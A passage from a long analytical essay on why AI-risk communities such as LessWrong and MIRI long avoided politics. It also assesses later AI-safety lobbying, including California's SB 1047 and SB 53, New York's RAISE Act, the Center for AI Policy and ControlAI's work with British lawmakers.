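If Yudkowsky had never written the essay but the same people had gathered on the same blog, the community would still have had a founder who disliked arguments about who should control AI. A commenter under Critch's post cited one of the aims Yudkowsky listed for coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, three years before the essay, which was to avoid giving people living today a reason to fight over how to set it up. This aim suggests that the essay partly expressed an attitude he already had and would probably have passed on in other ways.

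Members' tastes would also have been the same without the essay. People who enjoy decision theory and programming seldom plan careers in a legislator's office, and MIRI was recruiting for mathematical research. Critch's experience is some evidence that taste is not the whole explanation, since he found equally technical AI researchers outside the community more willing to discuss conflicts between many parties. Something about the community itself seems to have mattered, but by Critch's own account it could as easily have been loyalty to MIRI's framing of the problem, or the old policy of not provoking a race, as the essay.

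Some of the avoidance also had reasons unrelated to the essay. One commenter on the EA Forum listed the maxim as one of several causes, along with libertarian distrust of government, the expectation that AI would advance too fast for laws to matter, and the belief that the problem was purely technical. When asked what influence the essay had had, the commenter admitted to relying on social experience and intuition.

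Lack of money explains the early years better than the later ones. The Singularity Institute could not have afforded a lobbying operation in 2009, but once Open Philanthropy was making large grants for AI risk, the constraint was how donors and staff chose to spend the money. The 2026 post on political aversion estimated that of about 500 people working in AI-safety governance worldwide, only about 100 were trying to persuade officials, while the rest did research. An even split would have meant about 250 advocates. Dislike of politics may account for some of the shortfall, but the author also blamed the higher status of research and funders' fear that clumsy advocacy would backfire.

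These small numbers weaken the argument somewhat, because even 250 people would have been few against the technology industry, and many defeats might have happened anyway. They also strengthen it, because in a field with only about 100 advocates, ten more who had started in 2015 and knew how a bill moves through a committee could have made a noticeable difference when the first large AI bills arrived. The 2019 post shows that the essay could delay a person's entry into policy by years, but nobody knows how many others it delayed. A survey could ask people who now work in AI policy, and former LessWrong members who went into politics for other causes, when they first considered that work and what held them back.

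## Why AI-risk groups stayed away from governments, and when that changed

Yudkowsky's essay kept at least one person out of politics for years, but the people who shaped AI-risk groups usually gave other reasons for avoiding governments. They feared starting a race to build powerful AI, hoped researchers could make it safe without help from legislators, and did not expect regulation to work. If these were the real reasons, the groups should have changed course once the reasons no longer applied, whereas people less exposed to the norm against politics should have approached governments sooner if the norm was the cause.

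### The fear of starting a race

Yudkowsky's remark about people who asked "Friendly to who?" was part of a complaint about Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015. *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* quotes Yudkowsky's view that Musk had destroyed a vague sense of common purpose among people working on safe AI, which might have grown stronger with time. Yudkowsky acknowledged that someone much weaker than Musk might have done the same. Critch adds that the Singularity Institute once produced a large share of public discussion about advanced AI. Its members therefore had some reason to think that careless talk could set companies or states against each other.

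Game theory shows why silence could make sense. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) describes three games in which two players decide whether to build something powerful. Building uses 1 unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In a "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both lose 10 units. In the third game, building has an even chance of either result. One player's payoffs are as follows.

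| | Arms race | Certain destruction | Even chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, building is better whatever the other player does. When destruction is certain, holding back is better. With an even chance, each player does best by copying the other. If *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone yields 9 − 20*p*, which is worse than holding back when *p* is above 45%. If the other player is building, joining in yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10, so building is better unless *p* is above 90%.

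Between 45% and 90%, the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. Two governments that have never thought about superintelligence are both holding back. If someone tells them that superintelligence could destroy the world or give one country control of it, each may begin to expect the other to build.

Katja Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, drew the opposite lesson from the games, arguing that AI developers may not be in an arms race and that rivals who talk to each other might both hold back. She also stressed that the numbers in the games are invented. Staying silent can help prevent a race only while nobody is building advanced AI, and DeepMind and OpenAI were both doing so by 2015.

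Some people still worried about what governments would do if they took AI seriously. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, a post on the EA Forum, describes growing interest in how the US government might "wake up" to artificial general intelligence and how the prospect of a decisive advantage over other countries would affect the risk of extinction.

### Solving the problem first

A small group that expects to make superintelligence safe by itself has little need for legislators. Grace parodied this attitude in an imaginary conversation in which some people try to prevent a disaster by designing a perfectly good, godlike AI, and give up after fifteen years. When someone suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they are not delusional.

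Many people in the field also thought they had nothing useful to ask governments for. Freitas-Groff (2017), in *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence*, reports a predominant view that only research was useful and that even outreach to elites should wait. One reason was that nobody knew how to program a safe AI, so nobody could say what a law should require. This was a reasonable objection to writing detailed safety standards, but a weaker objection to building contacts and learning how legislatures work.

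People outside the community also thought it was too early. Andrew McAfee, who co-wrote *The Second Machine Age*, a bestseller about automation, considered explicit AI policy premature. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told the BBC much the same about regulation around the time his company's program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Hassabis ran a company that regulation might have restricted, and he knew people who worried about AI risk, so McAfee is better evidence that someone could reach this view independently of LessWrong.

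Grace's strongest criticism was that her colleagues put enormous effort into enormously difficult technical problems but treated political difficulties as a reason not to try. She wrote that if Yudkowsky had approached alignment that way in 2005, he would have given up. The political problem could still have been harder, but she thought most people had dismissed it before finding out.

### Friends in the industry and distrust of government

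By 2022 safety researchers had relationships with AI companies that they did not want to lose. Scott Alexander explained that August why they were reluctant to campaign against the industry, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which imagines oil companies and environmentalists going to the same parties. People worried about AI safety had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and these companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Alexander feared that a campaign would end this cooperation and that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

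He also expected such a campaign to slow the wrong companies, because only those that cared about safety would feel ashamed. He asked readers to choose between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 and China in 2048. The dates were made up, and he admitted the gap might be thirty years rather than four, which could be long enough to transform alignment research. His argument therefore depends heavily on how far behind the less careful developers are.

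Alexander considered working through government. One option was a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives hostile to technology and people concerned about biased algorithms. Another was a law that let only three large companies do advanced research, provided they went slowly. He described himself as a "sort-of-libertarian" who hated this idea but would accept it if necessary. But when he asked AI policy specialists for their plan, they said somebody else was probably working on it, or that it might be secret. He judged the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

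Alexander was weighing allies, rivals and reputations, so he was still thinking about politics, though his conclusion could have been wrong. Grace answered that AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and that asking them to be careful is not a betrayal. She added that even if safety researchers had to avoid offending the companies, other people could campaign instead.

Grace also rejected the objection that regulators understand too little about AI. The aim was to slow AI, and she argued that ignorant regulation slows industries all the time, usually by accident. Her examples were nuclear energy, human cloning and the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s even though the disease was killing 500,000 people a year. This answer works for someone who wants a broad slowdown, but not for someone who wants regulators to design good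 safety tests. The vaccine example also shows how much harm a careless rule can do.

Yudkowsky's own distrust of government went back decades. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) writes that supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked for his opinion. He told them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country, and they later added a provision against exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He was amazed that his words might have had any effect, and wrote that some politicians were much more sensible than "angry libertarian literature had led me to believe". Someone who expects politicians to ignore good arguments has a reason to avoid working with them, whether or not politics also damages people's thinking.

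Grace listed ten arguments against slowing AI and eight less respectable motives, but did not include the 2007 essay among them. The closest motive was discomfort with any project that brings people into conflict with others. Grace also agreed with another LessWrong writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject, and she thought the taboo still needed an explanation. The norm against politics may be part of that explanation.

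Charity law is a weaker explanation. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote on the EA Forum in December 2024 that the institute's charitable status limited its work in Washington. But MIRI had been a charity throughout, so its status cannot explain why it gave policy so little attention in 2013 and so much in 2024. Funders' fear of clumsy advocacy does not explain much either, since the largest funder paid for a good deal of policy work.

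### The people who did go to Washington

Researchers at Oxford were working on AI policy years before MIRI made it a priority. The university's Future of Humanity Institute published *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016), and the Centre for the Governance of AI grew out of the same institute. In 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Helen Toner, the OpenAI director, worked there.

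MIRI also engaged with the government in 2016, when the White House's science office held a workshop on the safety and control of AI and asked the public for information. MIRI replied that experts largely expected AI to surpass human reasoning eventually, but disagreed widely about when. The office's final report recommended research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them, which MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called very promising.

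By 2023 some people thought effective altruists had too much influence in Washington. In October of that year, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared this would draw Congress's attention to speculative disasters and away from harms AI was already causing. Some people in the wider effective altruist network had also supported export controls on AI chips bound for China, and effective altruists still disagree about whether these controls slowed a dangerous race or encouraged one.

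This record contradicts the claim that everyone worried about AI risk stayed away from government. The research centres advised officials, and the fellows worked for legislators who had their own priorities. But neither built a public following that could reward or punish politicians at an election, so the record is easier to reconcile with the narrower claim that they stayed away from mass politics. The movement could therefore have had unusual access to a few offices and still have been unprepared for a public fight over a bill.

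People in Oxford and at Open Philanthropy, who were further from LessWrong, began sustained policy work several years before MIRI, which fits the claim that the norm mattered. But MIRI also had the most invested in a technical solution, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the essay from the effect of MIRI's chosen work.

### MIRI's change of course

Opinion on LessWrong began to change before ChatGPT. According to the site's index page *Slowing Down AI*, a member who writes as "lc" published "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like" on 5 April 2022. It proposed persuading leading researchers to stop. The post has 687 points, and Grace's post has 558. Many readers welcomed the subject, whatever had kept people from raising it earlier.

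Yudkowsky was still pessimistic about political solutions in 2022. Grace quotes him as writing that if DeepMind and Anthropic backed off, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He thought restraint by every leading developer would only buy time unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. In his *Time* article of March 2023, he was no more hopeful about voluntary restraint, but he publicly called for the global halt he had earlier treated as practically out of reach.

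MIRI soon followed. On 29 November 2023 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, submitted evidence to a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" (Bourgon, *Written statement*, 2023). In January MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI (the most advanced systems) for a very long time.

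One would expect these changes if MIRI had stayed out of politics because it hoped for a technical solution. Yudkowsky had not revised or withdrawn the essay. The norm had weakened somewhat, because LessWrong's moderators stopped discouraging posts about US politics in about 2020 or 2021. But Grace still described something close to a taboo at the end of 2022, so the new policy had not been enough to get people discussing a slowdown.

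MIRI's account of its own motives is not conclusive, but the strategic reasons seem enough to explain why it stayed away from governments and why it changed. The norm probably made those reasons harder to question, because people who already thought politics was dangerous and unpleasant would have had little wish to check whether a treaty was less feasible than solving alignment.

MIRI also kept some of its old dislike of political bargaining. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Its staff thought that many other organisations were already compromising, that audiences were tired of political posturing, and that only a blunt message could lead to such drastic action.

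MIRI did not always insist on a shutdown. When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan, MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* recommended expanding the government's expertise, preserving American technological leadership, coordinating with China and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI argued that these steps made sense no matter how likely one thought extinction was, a common way to seek support from people who do not share one's main belief.

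### Yudkowsky's case for a treaty

Yudkowsky wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Opponents of AI regulation had argued that anyone who really expected extinction would have to support violence. Yudkowsky replied that violence would not prevent extinction.

Yudkowsky argues that no single executive, researcher or company determines whether someone builds superintelligence. He reasons that if Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If Google stopped its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one company, the company's rivals would buy the chips it would have used.

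He then contrasts AI with problems where partial success helps. Blocking one coal-fired power station leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. But if stopping 5% of AI research still let the other 95% cause extinction, it would only slightly postpone everyone's death, not save 5% of humanity. On this view, neither an attack on an AI company nor one conscientious company's unilateral decision to stop can save the world.

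The argument is much stronger against violence than against restraint by companies. Grace thinks even a short delay could be valuable, because a year gives eight billion people more time to act, and relations between countries or public opinion may change. If so, a company that pauses makes a treaty slightly more likely. Violence might also cause a delay, but it would reduce public sympathy for the movement, which Yudkowsky says has already happened.

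Commenters disagreed about whether political violence has worked in the past. One had reviewed research on protests and was 80% confident that violent protests probably do not work, and 90% confident that peaceful ones probably do. Another suspected that this research was biased, because violent movements that win can justify or conceal what they did. Yudkowsky's main argument does not depend on the answer, because a tactic that has overthrown governments could still fail to stop AI research worldwide.

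Yudkowsky wants an international treaty that would gather the expensive chips used to train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He argues that the treaty must cover the whole world because AI endangers people everywhere. He would normally let customers and sellers decide about products that endanger only willing customers, and let local law handle harm to bystanders, such as harm from cigarette smoke. But he thinks a product that can kill people on the other side of the planet requires international agreement.

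Yudkowsky accepts that the treaty would rest on force, but distinguishes lawful force from the violence of individuals. People can learn what a law forbids and avoid punishment, whereas they cannot predict who might attack them. One commenter objected that states also use force unpredictably, as when prosecutors enforce a law against some people and not others. Yudkowsky says only that a well-functioning state is predictable, so his distinction is weaker where governments ignore their own rules.

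The best-known part of the proposal comes from his 2023 article, where he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He says he meant conventional weapons, as a last resort after diplomacy had failed. In his example, North Korea steals chips and builds a secret data centre, and the United States and China warn it to shut the site down. He wants governments to state the threat plainly in advance, because wars can start when one side misreads another. On one account, Hitler took Britain's polite warnings about Poland as a sign that Britain would not fight.

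Yudkowsky cites the treaties and inspections that limited the spread of nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on these while they were enemies, without needing a world dictatorship. But both governments already believed that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for them, and Yudkowsky does not explain how to convince today's leaders that the same is true of AI.

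### The reply that a treaty needs voters

Kuperman, in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that politicians will not adopt such a programme just because they hear good arguments for it. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, but it remains illegal under federal law. The embargo on Cuba also remains, though more Americans have favoured ending it than opposed doing so since 1999. People had long known that asbestos causes cancer, but the Environmental Protection Agency banned one dangerous form only in 2024. Kuperman concludes that Congress often ignores popular measures unless ignoring them threatens its members' chances of re-election. He expects AI to be harder still, because the subject is complicated and the industry spends heavily on lobbying and elections.

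Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for people outside a subculture) similarly argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals. Kuperman's examples support the claim that public agreement is not enough, but they do not show that an electoral movement would be enough. Marijuana campaigners organised for decades and won many state votes without changing the federal ban.

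Kuperman proposed running Dustin Moskovitz, the funder behind Open Philanthropy, for president. One commenter did not see whom he was arguing against, since people on LessWrong had already endorsed candidates and several AI-safety groups were trying to influence politics. Another questioned the plan, suggesting with invented numbers that persuading the leading candidates might give a 10% chance that the winner would accept a treaty, while running an outsider might give a 1% chance of electing someone who already supported it. Kuperman answered that people could do both, and that politicians would not care about AI until voters clearly did.

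Running an outsider while also trying to persuade the other candidates helps only if the campaign does not make them less willing to listen. With a 1% chance of winning, the outsider would raise the total chance of a treaty from 10% to 10.9%. But if the campaign reduced the chance of persuading another winner from 10% to 9%, the total would be about 9.9%, slightly lower than without the campaign. If the campaign made rival candidates compete for voters worried about AI, the gain could be much larger than the outsider's chance of winning.

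Electing a president would also not be enough to ratify a treaty, because the US Constitution requires the approval of two thirds of the senators present. Supporters would almost certainly need votes from both parties. They would then have to persuade foreign governments, including China's, whose leaders American voters cannot remove.

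## What AI-safety lobbying achieved and where it failed

No legislature has voted on a treaty to stop superintelligence, but AI-safety groups have campaigned for ordinary laws since 2023. These campaigns test the claim that policy work suffered because its advocates lacked political skill. A defeat supports the claim only if a more experienced group with the same money would probably have won.

### California's first bill

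Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. Three organisations sponsored it, which in California means they helped write and lobbied for it. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was the closest of the three to the rationalists. The Center, a research group, had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and taken money from Open Philanthropy. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power.

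The bill covered AI models that took more than $100 million and more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage.

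OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union supported it. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobbying group in Washington, wrote in 2025 that the campaign owed part of its limited success to Hollywood actors who feared that AI would replace them.

Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, and said smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener had set the threshold high to spare small companies. A bill that met Newsom's objection would have covered more firms and probably drawn more opposition. An override was unlikely, since California's legislature had not overturned a veto in more than forty years.

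The best evidence of inexperience comes from the early drafts. One required developers to make statements about safety under penalty of perjury, and opponents told start-up founders that they could go to prison. Wiener removed the provision in August, after the opposition had organised. A more careful draft might have alarmed fewer start-ups, but the largest companies would still have had reasons to fight it. Wiener was also an experienced legislator who had sat in the state senate since 2016. The campaign failed when one official, the governor, vetoed the bill. He had already said publicly that it might have a chilling effect on the industry. The sponsors knew he might veto it, and it is not obvious what a more skilled group could have offered him.

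### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more openness from developers, and Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, along the same lines. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it with a new group, the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had once made grants at Open Philanthropy. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

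The Secure AI Project also worked on New York's RAISE Act with its authors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature passed the act in June 2025 with few votes against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislative leaders agreed to amend it.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for which developers it covers | Over $100 million spent training a model | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on training | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
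| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, $3 million for repeat violations |

Both surviving laws require large developers to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. Before these laws, safety plans were voluntary, and a company could drop its plan without breaking the law. The fines are small, however. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

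Campaigns in two states, led by different legislators, both lost a provision that would have banned the release of dangerous models. This suggests that the industry's influence or the governors' own caution mattered more than beginners' mistakes, although the campaigns shared some advisers and may have made the same error. By ordinary standards, the campaigners still did well, because they got two laws passed within about two years of starting, in a field that had hardly any.

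### The moratorium and the fight over preemption

The largest victory in Congress was defeating a moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety organisations, and musicians who wanted to keep state laws against imitating their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican whose state had passed such a law, negotiated a shorter moratorium and then abandoned the deal. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, led the successful effort to remove the moratorium from the bill.

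The final vote of 99 to 1 exaggerates the opposition to the moratorium. Republicans held 53 seats, so the 47 senators on the Democratic side needed only four Republican votes to strike it. Once its defeat was certain, nearly all the other senators voted against it too, including Ted Cruz, who had written the Senate's version.

AI-safety groups that campaigned against the moratorium included Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that has received money on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. But most of the political pressure came from state officials protecting their own powers and from people worried about children and artists. The episode is therefore little evidence of whether the AI-safety movement could have stopped the moratorium without them, and no evidence of whether it could get Congress to pass a law.

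President Trump's executive order of December 2025 threatened states with lawsuits and directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Congress had not passed such a law by the autumn of 2026. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but Congress could override both with a single act. Rival campaign groups spent heavily in 2026 to influence who would be elected to Congress.

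### The Center for AI Policy

Green-Lowe targeted Congress because, he argued, a new president can cancel an executive order and Congress can overrule a state, but Congress very rarely repeals its own laws.

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was the closest of these campaigns to the rationalists. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Thomas Larsen, its first chief executive, had done alignment research at MIRI. Its first money came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, according to *Introducing the Center for AI Policy and we're hiring*. The organisation behind LessWrong ran Lightspeed Grants. Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had spent years suing on behalf of injured or mistreated people, joined as legislative director and later took over as chief executive. He said he had been a rationalist and effective altruist for 15 years.

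Most of the original volunteers left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires. By 2025 it had ten employees, including people who had worked on Capitol Hill for at least a decade, and two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress. Green-Lowe counted 406 meetings with congressional offices in less than two years. He published a model law that would have made developers of the most advanced systems pay for private audits and let a small federal office block a release if an audit was inadequate. The law would also have let groups that had suffered at least $1 billion of damage in an AI disaster sue for compensation.

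Congress did not pass the bill, but CAIP had some smaller successes. Three senior offices accepted its changes to their draft bills. The changes would have strengthened the powers or independence of safety officials, but none of those bills became law, which Green-Lowe blamed on an unusually unproductive Congress. He said he could not name the offices without breaking Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders cannot check how much the changes mattered. He accepted that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with junior staff, and cited senior staff who contacted CAIP for advice as better evidence of its influence.

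Green-Lowe's example of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act supports the complaint that the movement neglected Congress. The 2024 bill would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who was buying synthetic DNA, in case someone used AI to design a biological weapon. CAIP was the only organisation listed as endorsing it. Green-Lowe thought that when nobody endorses such a bill, members of Congress conclude that experts do not consider the danger important. An endorsement costs almost nothing, so lack of money cannot explain why other AI-safety groups did not offer one.

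The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025. The year before, several donors had written six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 Green-Lowe asked Open Philanthropy, MIRI, Scott Alexander and at least five other funders, who all declined or did not reply. In May the center had about $150,000 in reserve and monthly costs of $133,000. According to a notice on its website, it stopped most of its work in June and laid off most of its staff. The Senate voted on the moratorium a few weeks later.

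Funders gave Green-Lowe few reasons. Some said other projects looked more promising, some that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, and some that they had heard poor reports of CAIP from third parties. People who knew the funders also blamed CAIP's own mistakes. They said it had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise, and that two founders had left early after disagreements about direction.

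Some of these are beginners' mistakes, so CAIP is the best example for the claim about inexperience. But they are mistakes in running an organisation, which a career in politics would not necessarily have prevented. They also probably did not stop a law from passing, since even a faultless team of ten would have struggled to get a system of compulsory audits through a Congress that passed almost nothing on AI.

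### Whether the movement paid for the wrong work

Green-Lowe argued in the rest of his 2025 series that people worried about AI should spend more on advocacy and less on research. He estimated that the movement had three researchers for every advocate working on US policy. To explain why research alone would not reach Congress, he calculated how long a typical staff member can spend on one proposal. Someone who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six policy areas has 500 hours for each. If an area contains 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if people are promoting 25 AI proposals, each gets one hour. Interruptions reduce that to perhaps 20 or 30 minutes, in which most staff members cannot evaluate an unfamiliar technical idea unless somebody comes to explain it.

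He summed up the argument by saying that the value of policy work is roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy behind them. If power is close to zero, better ideas achieve almost nothing. If quality rises in proportion to the share of people doing research, and power in proportion to the share doing advocacy, then three researchers to each advocate gives 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.19, while an even split gives 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. On these assumptions, the movement was getting three quarters of the value it could have had, a real but not disastrous loss.

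The formula also shows why funders might hesitate, since a bad idea has negative quality and stronger advocacy makes the result worse. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that there was no consensus even on whether speeding up AI development was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively supported some policies. Funders also feared that clumsy lobbying would turn AI safety into a partisan cause. Green-Lowe answered that by 2025 nobody could reasonably think the right amount of regulation was zero. A former CAIP colleague added that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not AI-safety groups took part.

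He suspected that the real cause was the funders' own background. He counted the equivalent of 19 academic researchers and five people with political expertise on the staff of the five main AI-safety funders. These figures are rough, because he counted a borderline case as half an expert and someone with a few internships as 15% of one. One reply was that the grant-making teams were tiny, that each new member had to be good at many things, and that Open Philanthropy already worked closely with people in Washington. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser (lukeprog on the forum) wrote that misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's team did and did not fund were spreading among rationalists and effective altruists.

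Money recommended by Open Philanthropy had gone to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so turning down CAIP did not amount to refusing to pay for lobbying. Tax law also discourages such grants, because many foundations cannot easily give to a 501(c)(4) group. A commenter on Green-Lowe's post suspected that several large funders might prefer projects that do not slow the AI industry down, because they have investments in AI companies or ties to people who do. The commenter was not confident of this and mentioned a counterexample, Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic who had funded CAIP.

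If every large funder has examined an organisation and declined, some of them probably know something unfavourable that they would rather not publish. That gives small donors a reason to hold back, but it also means that a group with an undeserved bad reputation has no way to clear its name.

This could have happened even if no one had read Yudkowsky's essay, since a grant-maker who has spent a career in research will find research easier to judge than lobbying. But the result resembles what critics of the norm describe, because a movement that had avoided politics for years had few people who could tell a good lobbyist from a bad one.

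### ControlAI in Britain

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence, began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024. By February 2026 it had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and had 112 supporters, according to *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (Alfour, 2026). Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy and had co-founded the London AI-safety company Conjecture, wrote that policy experts had warned ControlAI not to mention extinction to politicians, and that they had been wrong. In his experience, most lawmakers had never heard of the danger, and once they had, persuading them was the easiest step.

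Supporters sign a four-sentence statement saying that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called reducing the risk of extinction a priority, that specialised AI helps growth and public services, that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, so a cautious politician can sign without having decided whether they agree with it.

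One commenter on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* counted only 35 of the House of Commons' 650 members among the 112 lawmakers. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The commenter looked up what five of the MPs had said about AI and found one who had spoken about superintelligence. For comparison, 33 MPs had signed a motion that February about the dangers of chatbots. Another commenter said that having heard of the problem may be enough for politicians to sign a vague statement, but distinguished this from passing a law that costs companies a lot of money.

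A comparison with eight other British campaigns, published on the EA Forum in May 2026, reached a more favourable conclusion. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote it and disclosed the connection. By then ControlAI's campaign had 125 supporters, or about 94 a year, with roughly three staff working on the British parliament. About half of the politicians who were not already supporters when they attended a briefing went on to sign. ControlAI had started without contacts, famous backers or an established organisation behind it, while each of the other campaigns had at least one of these advantages.

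The same comparison shows that parliamentarians' signatures are only loosely connected to the passage of laws. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, but its bill has not become law. Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures for the Big Ask, its campaign for a climate law, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. But the Big Ask also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations.

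Signing a statement commits a politician to very little. Signers don't have to decide which companies a rule would cover or what would happen to those that break it, and companies have no need to fight a statement that imposes nothing on them. SB 1047 had much stronger support, with recorded majority votes in both chambers, and it still failed. In Britain the government also controls most of Parliament's time, so backbench supporters can seldom force a vote. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a poll in which 89% of Britons wanted an independent AI regulator with real powers, while the government's promised AI bill remained stalled.

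Some supporters have done more than sign. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, which ControlAI helped draft, to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment when the EA Forum comparison appeared. A vote on it would be better evidence of ControlAI's influence than more signatures.

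There are similar early signs in other countries. In Canada, one ControlAI employee got a cross-party group of MPs to state their concern publicly and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, according to *Best practices already exist*. The same post counts 39 members of the US Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from "a handful" in early 2023. It adds that the number doubles about every five and a half months, but that cannot be true of the whole period. If "a handful" means five, doubling at that rate would have produced a number larger than the whole of Congress, and the growth to 39 implies a doubling time of a little over a year.

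ControlAI, a small team without contacts, briefed 150 lawmakers in little more than a year. This suggests that newcomers don't need many years to get politicians to listen, and that the movement could have done the same much earlier, though fewer politicians might have listened before ChatGPT.

### The objection that the strategy was wrong

All these arguments assume that more effective lobbying would have made people safer. Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who studies industrial economics, denies this in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025), an essay published in the magazine *Palladium*. The LessWrong member who recommended the essay on the site called it an outsider's account, but a commenter pointed out that Landau-Taylor had long been on the edges of the rationalist community.

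Landau-Taylor argues that people who warned that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful persuaded entrepreneurs to build it. Peter Thiel, a donor to the Singularity Institute, met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events and became DeepMind's first investor. Musk and Sutskever attended a conference on AI safety months before they helped found OpenAI. Landau-Taylor says he raised the danger that such warnings would have this effect with leading rationalists in 2013, and that they accepted it was plausible but showed little interest.

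Landau-Taylor expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. He claims that whenever the US government has become convinced in the past hundred years that a new technology is important, it has developed it for military use. If lobbyists convince Congress that AI will decide humanity's future, he thinks the research will move from private companies to the state, probably with the same researchers. He also rejects the aim of buying time, because a delay helps only if society will handle AI better later, and he believes American institutions are getting worse. He would rather people worked to make government, universities and companies more competent, which would be useful whenever superintelligence arrived.

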